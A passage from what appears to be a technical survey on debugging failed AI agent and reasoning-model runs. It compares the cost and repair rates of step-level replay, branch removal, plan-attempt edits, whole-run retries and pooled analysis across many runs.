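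On the long Magentic-One runs, reading the whole log took 17,106 tokens on average. Binary search took 34,659, almost exactly twice as many, as the formula predicts. Step-by-step reading took 87,720, only about five times as many as one full reading, although reading a 52-step run to the end this way would take about 26 times as many. The judge evidently tended to stop early, so it never read most of the later steps.

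The combined method, which names an agent first and then checks only that agent's steps, used 149,177 tokens, more than the other two readings put together. This is probably because a judge that can choose from only one agent's steps reads further before it flags one. The combined method was also the most accurate of the four.

Rereading the whole log a few times is a way to check an answer with less reading than step-by-step inspection. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) prompts the judge on the second pass to treat its first answer as untested and evaluate every candidate again. On the third pass, the judge may change its answer only to an earlier cause that it can support with an exact quotation. Three passes over 144 steps require reading 432 steps, about 4% of the step-by-step total.

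### What caching saves

Much of this reading is repeated, and a server can avoid some of the repetition by caching. It stores the intermediate results it computed for a stretch of text and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. The table applies caching to the average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study, leaving out instructions and the judge's short verdicts.

| Procedure | Model calls | Tokens read, no cache | Tokens read, ideal cache | Trace tokens generated |
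|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the trace once | 1 | 4,200 | 4,200 | 0 |
| Binary search | 8 | 8,400 | 4,200–8,400 | 0 |
| Reread the prefix at every step | 144 | 305,000 | 4,200 | 0 |
| 100 rollouts from every step | 14,400 | 30 million | 4,200 | 30 million |

Caching removes nearly all the repeated reading but none of the generation, because every rollout is new text. The model must generate that text one token at a time, and each new token still requires attending to the whole stored prefix. Step-by-step reading still needs 144 separate verdicts.

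An edit invalidates the cache from that point on, because the stored results for each token depend on everything before it. If a debugger corrects sentence 8 and keeps sentences 9 to 143, the server must reprocess all the sentences it kept after the edit. Binary search has a similar problem when it moves to the second half of a log, because that text no longer follows the same beginning.

### Restoring an agent's environment

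A cached prefix restores the record of an agent's run, but not the state of the computer the agent was working on. Agents usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) divides a sandbox's state into its filesystem and its process memory, and explains why a debugger has to restore both together. Some coding agents, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset their files with the version-control program Git, which doesn't reset running programs. For example, an agent might load a table into a Python session, delete some rows and save the file. Resetting the file restores the rows on disk, but the session still holds the shorter table.

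Saving a full copy of the sandbox solves that problem, but restoring the copy doesn't undo changes made outside the sandbox. In a comparison of such tools, *Planarian* (2026) lists Podman, a common program for running sandboxes, as able to restore local state but not remote state, so a booking on an airline's server would remain after the reset.

*TenonAgent* (2026) rebuilds a sandbox from scratch between actions only if the conversation history is stored outside the sandbox, each action runs as a fresh process, all lasting changes are in designated folders, and the last action has finished. If an agent starts a web server and then tests it, the test depends on a process left running by an earlier action, so the system keeps that sandbox running.

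*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that saves every agent's state before each message so that a developer can return to any message, edit it and let the agents continue in a new branch. The restoration is approximate. For the web-browsing agent, the tool saves the page's address and scroll position, but not the scripts running on the page or the state of the remote site. Epperson and colleagues call this "good enough" because agents look at their surroundings again before they act. That is reasonable for exploring a run, but a measurement of one step's effect would also include the effects of anything the tool failed to restore.

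Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. A debugger has to block these actions during replay or substitute a simulated service, and either may change how the agent behaves. Reusing recorded tool results avoids new side effects, but it works only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If an edit leads the agent to search for something else, the recording has no result to return. Live tools can handle new calls, but a search engine's results may change from one day to the next, and that change can look like an effect of the edit.

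### The time that replays take

Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers, who had to restart a run from the beginning to test each change. If an error came late in the run, they waited a long time to see it. Errors also did not always recur, so the developers needed several runs to trust a fix.

AGDebugger lets people edit a run without restarting it, but they still have to read the messages. In the first part of a study with 14 participants, six people looked for errors in failed runs of 71 and 90 messages. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. In the second part, the other eight received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. They made 24 edits, about one per person every ten minutes. Two of the eight succeeded, and both had edited messages near the start of the run.

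Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, but they often could not tell whether an edit had worked, because the agents sometimes did not act on a changed message and a different result could be due to chance. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times, which brings back the factor N.

He and colleagues replayed their coding agent automatically, under conditions that made replay unusually easy. The agent could read files but not change them. They fixed the time zone, the terminal width and other settings, then repeated 100 actions three times each and got identical output every time. They also checked that the agent had never summarised its own history to save space. When an agent does that, the log no longer shows the model's exact input, so a debugger can't rebuild the prefix faithfully.

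The 1,901 continuations took 12.7 hours, or about 24 seconds each and 20 minutes per task, and they covered only five points in each run. Given how much the outcomes varied, detecting a change of 0.10 in recall 80% of the time would take about 53 replays per point. Testing every step of a 20-step run would therefore take 1,060 continuations, or about seven hours at the same pace. If each continuation also had to run a five-minute test suite, the total would be about 95 hours. Running many sandboxes in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

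### Predicting replay results

One way to spend less is to predict which events a replay would find important and test only those. Cha and colleagues built a predictor that makes no model calls when it ranks the events of a new run. It first turns the run into a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls, memory writes and handovers between agents. It then computes 13 features for each event, including:

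- how central the event is in the graph, and whether other events have to pass through it
- whether later steps keep using what it stored or retrieved
- how new its content is, and whether the agents disagree
- signs of uncertainty, and signals from the model's internal state where the log includes them

A set of 400 small decision trees combines these features into a ranking, in milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

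To train the trees, Cha and colleagues first had to run the replays. They removed each event, reran the rest and recorded an effect:

effect = change in outcome + λₛ × change in state + λₗ × change in path

The two λs are fixed weights, so an event can rank high because it changed the run's path, even if the outcome stayed the same. These replays add work to the training stage, so they are worthwhile only if a developer will debug many similar runs.

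The main score, top-five recall, measures how well the predictor's five picks cover the events that replay ranks highest. The predictor scored 0.93 on families of traces excluded from its training data, while a simpler version that gave each feature one fixed weight scored 0.73. In an earlier comparison in the paper, active replay, which reruns a shortlist of events, scored 0.91 with an average of 11.8 replay calls per trace.

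Prediction's 0.93 and active replay's 0.91 come from different evaluations, so they don't show that prediction beats replay. Ranking events by centrality alone scored 0.65 in the earlier evaluation and 0.74 in the later one. Active replay also exceeds the "upper bound" of 0.89 given in the earlier table, so a difference of 0.02 means little. Cha and colleagues say that active replay is more accurate when the budget allows it.

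The traces were also much easier than real failures. Most were public question-answering, summarisation and programming datasets converted into agent-like records, and the replays were deterministic. About 42% of events counted as high-effect, whereas only 0.5–2% of steps were consequential in the reasoning traces Du and colleagues measured. Choosing five events at random already scored 0.45. On the programming traces, the score rose from 0.00 with fixed weights to 1.00 with decision trees, which suggests the important event looks much the same in all of those traces. Several "unseen" families were variants of a dataset that also appears in other families, so the predictor may have trained on traces very similar to its test traces.

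Removing an event also tests something different from correcting it. A predictor trained on single removals would give a low rank to both copies of the mistake in the free-pens example.

Cha and colleagues also tested traces that a small Qwen3 model wrote by itself. The fixed-weight predictor's ranking had an average correlation of 0.55 with the replay results, compared with 0.29 for centrality. But on two of the three tasks, choosing the last five events found the top ones about as well as the predictor did, and active replay found them all with 7–11 model runs.

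The researchers had to train a new predictor for Who&When because its logs lack most of the information needed to compute the 13 features. The new predictor used properties of each message that are easy to compute, such as its position, its length and whether it contained signs of an error. The table shows how often this predictor and several other methods identified the labelled step.

| Method | Algorithm-built teams | Magentic-One |
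|---|---|---|
| Choose the longest step | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for this task | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Cha and colleagues' predictor | 36.5% | 24.1% |

The predictor matched these language models without calling one, but it had the advantage of training on other labelled runs from the same benchmark. On the long runs, choosing the longest message did as well as Claude Sonnet 4, so part of the predictor's success may come from the kinds of message that annotators tend to label. Newer judges, such as GPT-5.6, do better on both sets of runs.

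A predictor of this quality is most useful for making a shortlist of events to replay. Replaying five events from a 50-event run instead of all 50 cuts the number of continuations by 90%, but the shortlist only helps if it includes the event that matters.

### Signals from inside the model

Other low-compute methods use numbers a model produces while reading a trace. *StepFinder* (2026) finds the faulty step from numerical representations of the log, without generating text. It takes 0.61 seconds for a short Who&When run and 3.56 seconds for a long one, about a tenth of the time step-by-step reading takes.

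Signals that take little compute do not always agree with replay results. Bogdan et al. looked for sentences that receive particular attention from later text, but this attention correlated only weakly (0.22) with the sentences' effects on later text under resampling. He et al. tested whether replays varied more at points where the agent's next action was hard to predict. The correlation was −0.09, too weak to help decide which points to replay.

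The classifiers that Nikankin and colleagues trained on activations look more promising. They predict whether a step is important from only the text up to that step, so one pass over the trace covers every step. A classifier that uses one model's activations can also predict fairly well which steps are labeled important in another model's traces, which could help when the other model's weights are unavailable.

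Nikankin and colleagues' classifier distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, but the test had equal numbers of each. If only 20% of the steps in a trace are important and the classifier is right 80% of the time about both kinds, half of the steps it flags as important will be removable. The test also left out steps that were removable only in the second stage of their procedure, which were probably the harder cases. Because all the traces were correct, the classifier learned which steps support a right answer, which may not help it find the step that caused a wrong answer.

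Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to the same text. One version has been through reinforcement learning, and the other, called the reference, is the model from before that training. For an action a after a prefix s, their score is

progress advantage = β × ln(P_trained(a | s) / P_reference(a | s))

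where β is a positive constant from training. If training raised the probability of a token from 0.10 to 0.30, the logarithm is about 1.10. If training lowered it from 0.20 to 0.05, the logarithm is about −1.39. Oh and colleagues combine the token scores within each step and blame the step with the lowest score. This takes one pass through each version of the model and no rollouts, so there is no environment to restore.

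The score provably equals a step's advantage if the trained model is the best possible solution to its training objective. That is a strong condition, and the advantage is relative to the training rewards, which may not match the task at hand. On the Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the method performed nearly as well as AgenTracer without any training for the purpose.

Developers rarely release the reference model, the exact version from before reinforcement learning, so outsiders have to substitute an earlier base model. Oh and colleagues tested this substitution on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, by using the score to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. The chosen attempt was successful every time with the true reference, but using the base model beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

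## Debugging by branch, plan attempt or whole run

Most of these costs grow with the number of steps, so debugging in larger units can reduce them. A run of 200 steps may contain only a few branches and two or three plan attempts, and it has one outcome. There are far fewer units to check, but replacing a larger unit throws away more text that may have been sound.

### A trace as a tree

A branch is a line of reasoning that the model follows until it completes or abandons it. Branches are hard to pick out in plain text because the model often switches between them without marking the change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, recover them by rebuilding the trace as a tree, in three stages:

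1. **Parser:** A language model labels each step with one of seven operations. The step may derive a result, assume a hypothesis, check a result, reject something, commit to an answer, restate a result or add nothing. The parser also puts the content into a fixed form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" count as the same fact.
2. **Engine:** An ordinary program adds the step to the tree. Each node holds a result together with everything the model had established on the way to it. An assumption opens a branch, and a rejection closes one.
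3. **Failure rules:** Eleven rules compare the step with the tree as it stood before. Some use checks written for the task, such as whether a correct solution is still reachable from a given node.

In one logic puzzle, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model splits the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it leaves Case 2, although that case could still lead to the solution. Step 90 contradicts the assumption behind Case 1. The model correctly rejects Case 1 at step 112 and switches away from it at step 113. A detector that looks for words such as "alternatively" flags both step 86 and step 113, though only step 86 was a mistake. A process reward model missed the contradiction at step 90 and flagged the correct rejection at step 112.

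Li and colleagues compared ARBOR with such local signals on logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning problems. They set each signal's threshold to flag the same share of text as ARBOR, and four researchers then judged the flagged steps.

| Failure | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction that earlier results don't support | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| | Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
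| | Low token confidence | 11% | 11% |
| Searching on after a correct answer | ARBOR | 77% | 87% |
| | Text after the first answer | 11% | 13% |
| Leaving a line that could still succeed | ARBOR | 32% | 71% |
| | Switch words | 27% | 62% |

ARBOR is far better than the other methods at finding bad deductions, which are usually what people want to find when debugging. It is barely better than searching for switch words at finding branches the model left too early, and the judges rejected two-thirds of its flags for these. For repeated steps, its precision was 64%, compared with 62% for a measure of text similarity. The recall figures are also too high, because they count only confirmed failures that at least one method had flagged.

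The tree can also be used to estimate the effects of each kind of failure. For each kind, the table gives the median share of a trace's tokens that follow from one failure, and an odds ratio. The ratio compares the odds of a wrong answer in traces with and without that failure, adjusted for length and task.

| Failure | Tokens that follow from it | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to an answer that the results or the task contradict | 4.9% | 10.12 |
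| Deriving a result that earlier results don't permit | 2.6% | 2.90 |
| Abandoning a subgoal that was still achievable | 46.7% | 1.24 |
| Abandoning a branch that could still succeed | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Rejecting such a branch for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| Deriving the same result again | 0.3% | 0.98 |

Bad deductions are associated with wrong answers, while abandoned branches mostly take up time. The highest ratio is high partly by definition, since an answer that contradicts the task is wrong. The token figures for abandoned branches are upper estimates of waste because they include everything the model wrote before it returned, even reasoning that solved the problem another way.

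The most useful finding for debugging is that most wrong answers, but few right ones, depended on a derivation that did not follow from earlier results. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of such derivations. A debugger with the tree can trace the final answer back through the results it rests on and ignore the other branches.

The method still needs one model call per step but doesn't need rollouts. It works only on tasks with a finite search space and checkable answers, and Li and colleagues tuned it to Qwen3 models. They did not test whether correcting the failures it finds would change the outcome.

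### Removing a failed branch

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing a branch from a trace. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert traces into graphs and mark the branches that the reasoning model had abandoned. In ten reasoning models, attempts at the same question were more often right when a smaller share of their steps lay in abandoned branches. Picking the one of 64 attempts with the smallest share raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5–13% over a random choice, without an answer key.

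They then took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, all on competition mathematics. For each trace, they located the first and last failed branches and generated eight continuations from each of three prefixes: one ending just after the failed branch, one ending just before it, and one with the branch replaced by a short summary.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
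|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised the success rate by 8–14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt biases the model even after it has backtracked. Their results fit that explanation, but cutting the traces anywhere would probably have produced part of the gain. All these traces ended in wrong answers, so the chance of success must have fallen to zero by the end of each one. Cutting off the latest part therefore tends to raise that chance, whatever that part contains. A control that removed an equally long stretch of ordinary reasoning would have shown how much of the gain was due to the branch.

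For both models, cutting the trace before the first failed branch and restarting there worked better than doing so before the last one. The experiment also included no fresh attempts from the problem alone, so these figures don't show that the remaining prefix was worth keeping.

A summary still records that an approach failed, and in three of the four rows it scored only one or two points lower than removal. For GPT-oss-120B's first failed branch, however, the summary lost most of the gain.

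*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides traces more simply, for training. A segment ends wherever the model states an answer, and a program compares that answer with the key. Training then rewards segments that lead to a right answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one, even within the same trace. The method requires no step labels, and across three models it raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 4.1 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. Finding the boundaries takes no model calls, but a trace that states only one answer can barely be divided.

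### Repairing one plan attempt at a time

A failed agent run may contain several trials, or plan attempts, with different faults. Ma and colleagues, whose review of Who&When had left them doubting many of its labels, built DoVer to test suspected mistakes instead of matching them to a label. It has four stages:

1. **Segmentation:** A model reads the log and marks every point where the agents made a new plan, which cuts the run into trials.
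2. **Attribution:** For each trial, a model names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason.
3. **Intervention:** A model turns that suspicion into an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to its instructions for another agent.
4. **Execution:** The system restores the run just before the suspect step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

Ma and colleagues applied DoVer to Magentic-One on three sets of web and file tasks, and to a different team of agents on GSMPlus, a set of altered grade-school mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o for both the agents and the debugging.

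| Task set | Failed cases | Edited trials | Successful reruns | Inconclusive trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 26 | 72 | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 26 | 99 | 17.6% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA Level 1 tasks | 26 | 63 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 214 | 198 | 49.0% | Not reported |

The GSMPlus figure leaves out about a third of the failures. DoVer produced edits for only 141 of the 214 failed cases, partly because the model sometimes misclassified failed runs as free of mistakes.

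DoVer counts a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts the suspicion as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two reruns but make little or no progress. In one refuted trial, the model attributed the failure to the web agent not finding a file, but the agent had already opened that file. The edit added an instruction to open it, the agent did so, and the run failed again.

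When a trial is inconclusive, it is usually because the agents did not follow the edit. One task required the agents to find a paper linked at the bottom of a news article. The edit told the web agent to jump to the end of the page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen instead, so the trial could not show whether the suspicion was right. On the two harder sets, most of DoVer's trials were inconclusive.

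Ma and colleagues read the inconclusive GAIA runs and found two recurring problems with the web agent, which had no scrolling tool and could not process PDF files. No edit to a message could have supplied these abilities. After they fixed both problems, DoVer's edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive. Ma and colleagues do not report runs with the fixes but without the edits, so it is unclear whether the edits were still necessary.

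The DoVer paper also compares DoVer with two methods that work from the end of a run. One is a version of Self-Refine, and the other gives the agents a criticism of their final answer and lets them continue for one more round. Neither repaired any of the 26 failed GAIA cases, whereas 17.6% of DoVer's reruns succeeded. The first figure counts cases and the second counts reruns, so they aren't directly comparable. DoVer had about four trials per case and three reruns per trial, which gave a typical case about 12 chances to succeed. Its 16 validated trials could belong to 16 different cases or to only a handful. DoVer did better either way, but with 26 cases, a method that repairs 10% of failures would still repair none about 6% of the time.

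More importantly, Ma and colleagues report no comparison with plain reruns, in which the agents continue from the same point without an edit. If such reruns succeeded 30% of the time, an edit with no effect would still pass the two-out-of-three test in 22% of trials.

Their data offer a rough substitute. All 57 tasks from Who&When came from failed runs. Nobody can replay the published logs, so Ma and colleagues first ran the agents on those tasks again, and five of the 57 new runs (9%) succeeded. DoVer's success rate on the remaining tasks was about twice that, even though the agents had now failed them twice, so the edits probably helped. The evidence is weaker for GSMPlus, where the agents solved 91% of the problems on the first attempt, so many of the failures may have been bad luck.

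In *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Lu and Zhang (2026) retested DoVer alongside three other methods on the same failed runs with the same four models. Their own method, MARS, saves the state after every step and searches a tree of possible repairs. It can go back to an earlier state, continue with advice added to the prompt, or continue without advice. It runs the agents for only four steps at a time, then a judge scores the partial run against a list of 14 common failure patterns.

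The table converts their GAIA results into the share of failed runs each method repaired. The token column gives the average per failed run with GPT-5.4-mini.

| Method | Failed runs repaired, range over four models | Tokens per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Written reflection, added near the end of the run | 3–12% | 1.84 million |
| One repair at a time, in sequence | 6–25% | 1.24 million |
| DoVer | 9–25% | 1.02 million |
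| MARS | 21–38% | 1.46 million |

DoVer did about as well as a simple loop that tries one repair after another, so dividing the run into trials gave no clear advantage. Keeping continuations short seems to matter more. In a test on 66 tasks, a version of MARS that always ran the agents to the end used 3.1 million tokens and brought the pass rate to 22.7%. The normal version used 0.9 million and reached 30.3%, though that is a difference of only five tasks. This study doesn't include a plain rerun either, so we can't tell whether MARS does better than fresh attempts using a million tokens.

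### Starting the run again

Retrying requires no diagnosis. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a run succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. CausalFlow, by comparison, uses 120 continuations for a 40-step run.

The 83% is useful only if a checker can recognise the successful attempt. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the debugger stops at the first accepted answer. Within five attempts, the debugger then gets a right answer 73% of the time, a wrong answer 17% of the time, and no accepted answer 10% of the time.

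The formula also applies to the success rate on a single problem, not to an average over many problems. A model that always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 30%, but giving it five attempts at each problem doesn't raise that rate. The value of retrying therefore depends on how many failures are due to chance.

Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, studied failures of small models, mostly with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They collected 1,423 problems that a model had failed at least once in ten attempts. Retrying was enough for 43% of them, and nothing they tried worked on 20%. On the other 37%, retrying failed at least half the time and another intervention beat it by at least five percentage points. The 37% figure is probably too high, because it is based on the best of four interventions,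 each measured with only a few attempts.

The other interventions change how the model chooses its next token. Most of them mix in predictions from the model as it was before post-training, which can promote a token that the current model ranks too low. Islah and colleagues also tested self-debugging, in which the model explains its mistake and revises its answer. The table shows the share of failed problems that each method solved within three rounds.

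| Model size | Task | Problems | Self-debugging | Retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Predicting what code does | 195 | 60.0% | 65.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Grade-school mathematics | 195 | 91.8% | 51.8% |
| 1.7 billion | Predicting what code does | 201 | 74.6% | 59.2% |
| 1.7 billion | Grade-school mathematics | 124 | 86.3% | 95.2% |
| 4 billion | Predicting what code does | 49 | 22.4% | 28.6% |
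| 4 billion | Grade-school mathematics | 56 | 92.9% | 76.8% |

Each method is ahead in three of the six rows, with no consistent pattern by size or task. Neither did well on the 4-billion-parameter model's code failures. Mixing in the older model's predictions at one point in the trace solved 57.1% of those failures, which means many were repairable, but not by retrying or verbal self-criticism.

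It is hard to tell in advance which failures need something other than a retry. Islah and colleagues wrote a rule that chooses an intervention from the token probabilities of the failed traces. On the 37% of problems where another intervention could help, the rule raised the success rate from 16.3% to 28.5%, but on the rest it did 7.2 points worse than retrying. Over all problems, it scored 37.3%, compared with 37.2% for retrying. A user can't apply the rule only where it helps, because finding those problems requires trying every intervention first.

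The exact point of intervention also seemed to matter little. Mixing in the older model at a random position worked better than at a specially detected one for Qwen3 models, worse for a DeepSeek-R1 model and equally well for a Phi-4 model.

Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, measured the benefit of retrying separately from the benefit of a diagnosis. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that had to lift and stack cubes. The researchers allowed up to five retries for each of 252 failed programs and reset the scene before every retry.

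| What the model did on each retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Edited the failed program, with advice | 21.4% |
| Wrote a new program, without advice | 68.3% |
| Wrote a new program, with advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Wrote a new program, with advice meant for other failures | 86.1% |
| Wrote a new program, with one fixed set of advice for the task | 86.1% |

The advice consisted of short instructions, such as to grasp an object before lifting it. It helped, but matching it to the failure made no detectable difference. The diagnosis used only 14 broad labels, so a more precise diagnosis might have done better. Giving the advice before the first attempt raised the initial success rate from 19.3% to 36.9% on 700 new scenes, although that prompt also contained a different general instruction. Bad advice can do harm, as when advice to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery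 from 97.5% to 82.5% on a task that required gripping a nut by its rim.

Editing the failed program was by far the worst method, perhaps because the model changed too little of it. The editing prompt also had different instructions, so the cause is uncertain. The result may not apply to other kinds of programs, since Self-Refine revised short Python programs well.

*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compared fresh attempts with restarts from the middle of a run. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given five command-line tasks, with five trials of each method per task and a million tokens per trial. The fresh-start method used the tokens for three separate attempts. The restart method made one attempt, saved the state of the whole machine at promising points, and started up to two new agents from those saved states. Fresh starts solved the task in 17 of 25 trials, and restarts solved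 it in 6 of 25.

Some saved states contained a plausible but wrong solution, and the new agent kept building on it. The new agents also had the machine but not the previous agent's conversation, so they had to work out the state of the task again. One new agent used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000 over 11. Restarts would probably do better if the agent kept its history, as it does in ordinary local repair. Nobody corrected a mistake in this experiment, so it shows only that a saved halfway point does not help much by itself.

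### Pooling many failed runs

A single failed run rarely shows whether its fault was a one-off. Suppose an agent's search module reports an error in 20 of 100 runs. Of those 20 runs, 16 (80%) fail, compared with 24 (30%) of the other 80. The 50-point difference has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison doesn't require measuring any single step, but it can mislead if hard tasks cause both the search errors and the failures.

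Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of analysis in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*. Their method, STRACE, reads the agent's source code and maps which modules use one another's output. A program then scans all the logs, calculates how often a run fails when a given module reports an error, and looks for recurring patterns such as loops. STRACE uses these results to select a few representative runs, then follows the map backwards from the visible error to the module where the problem began. It then adds general rules to that module's prompt.

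The method improved an agent that has 16 modules with adjustable prompts and writes machine-checkable proofs about Rust programs. The agent's success rate on test tasks rose from 42.5% to 58.5%, while the best competing method for improving prompts reached 47.2%.

In one analysis of 200 tasks, STRACE selected 25 runs for closer study and traced the visible error to an earlier module in 12 of them. In one run, a repair module repeated itself until time ran out, which STRACE attributed to an earlier decision to send the task to that module. A language model made these judgements, and Chang and colleagues did not check them by replaying the runs.

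Pooling runs seems to have helped more than locating the error precisely within each one. On 50 tasks, the full method succeeded 56% of the time and cost $2.96 to run. When Chang and colleagues removed the selection of representative runs, success fell to 46% and the cost rose to $8.45. When they instead removed the backward tracing and showed the model only the module with the visible error, success fell to 54%, one task fewer than the full method.

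Pooled analysis improves the agent's future runs but doesn't repair the one that failed. It also misses rare faults, and STRACE needs access to the agent's code. But pooled analysis can reveal causes outside the trace. Ma and colleagues found the missing scrolling tool by looking for problems that recurred across several runs.

### Where finer location still pays

No experiment has tested all these units on the same tasks. Aphale and Singh come closest to comparing a repair with a fresh attempt, since every method started from the same failures and used the same model. Graviet and Shah used the same tasks, model and token budget for each method, but their restarts included no correction. Islah and colleagues tested retrying and self-debugging on the same failed problems. Lu and Zhang compared four repair methods on the same runs and models but did not test fresh attempts. Most of these tests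 used small or inexpensive models, so the results could differ for the strongest models.

Locating an error more precisely is worthwhile when it takes little effort. *REPOT* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes a plan as a program and a checker replays it. If an action fails, the checker identifies the exact point of failure, and the model rewrites only the rest of the plan. On 100 problems, 14 needed a repair, and those 14 used an average of 2,610 tokens, compared with 1,820 for the others. However, accuracy and average token use were about the same as with a plain retry, so even locating errors exactly and without extra effort brought no clear gain on these short problems.

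The gain is larger when the early part of a run is hard to reproduce. Graviet and Shah built a task that stored the agent's progress in a database outside version control. With 200,000 tokens each, agents that started from a full copy of the machine solved it in four of five attempts, while agents that started afresh or with only the saved code changes never did.

Locating a step also helps when retrying has already failed, as it did with the repeated failures that Canale and Soulis collected.

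The table sets the units side by side. The repair rates come from different tasks and models, so they do not rank the units.

| Unit | What it locates | Calls needed | Measured repair | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | One sentence or action | One continuation for every step, edit and repeat | Bonagiri and colleagues: 43% of failed runs, with most outcomes predicted by a model | Faults in plans, tools or missing information |
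| Branch | An abandoned or unsound line of reasoning | Feng and colleagues: a model's graph of the trace, plus continuations. Li and colleagues: one call per step | Feng and colleagues: success rate up 8–14 points after removal | Useful results inside the branch |
| Trial | A plan and one suspect message | A few calls for diagnosis, plus three reruns per trial | Ma and colleagues: 18–49% of reruns. Lu and Zhang: 9–25% of failed runs | Faults that no message can fix |
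| Whole run | Nothing | One full run per attempt, plus a check of the answer | Aphale and Singh: 68% of failures within five retries | All progress, and any explanation |
| Many runs | A component that fails repeatedly | Dozens or hundreds of runs, plus one analysis | Chang and colleagues: success on test tasks up from 42.5% to 58.5% | Rare faults, and the failed run itself |
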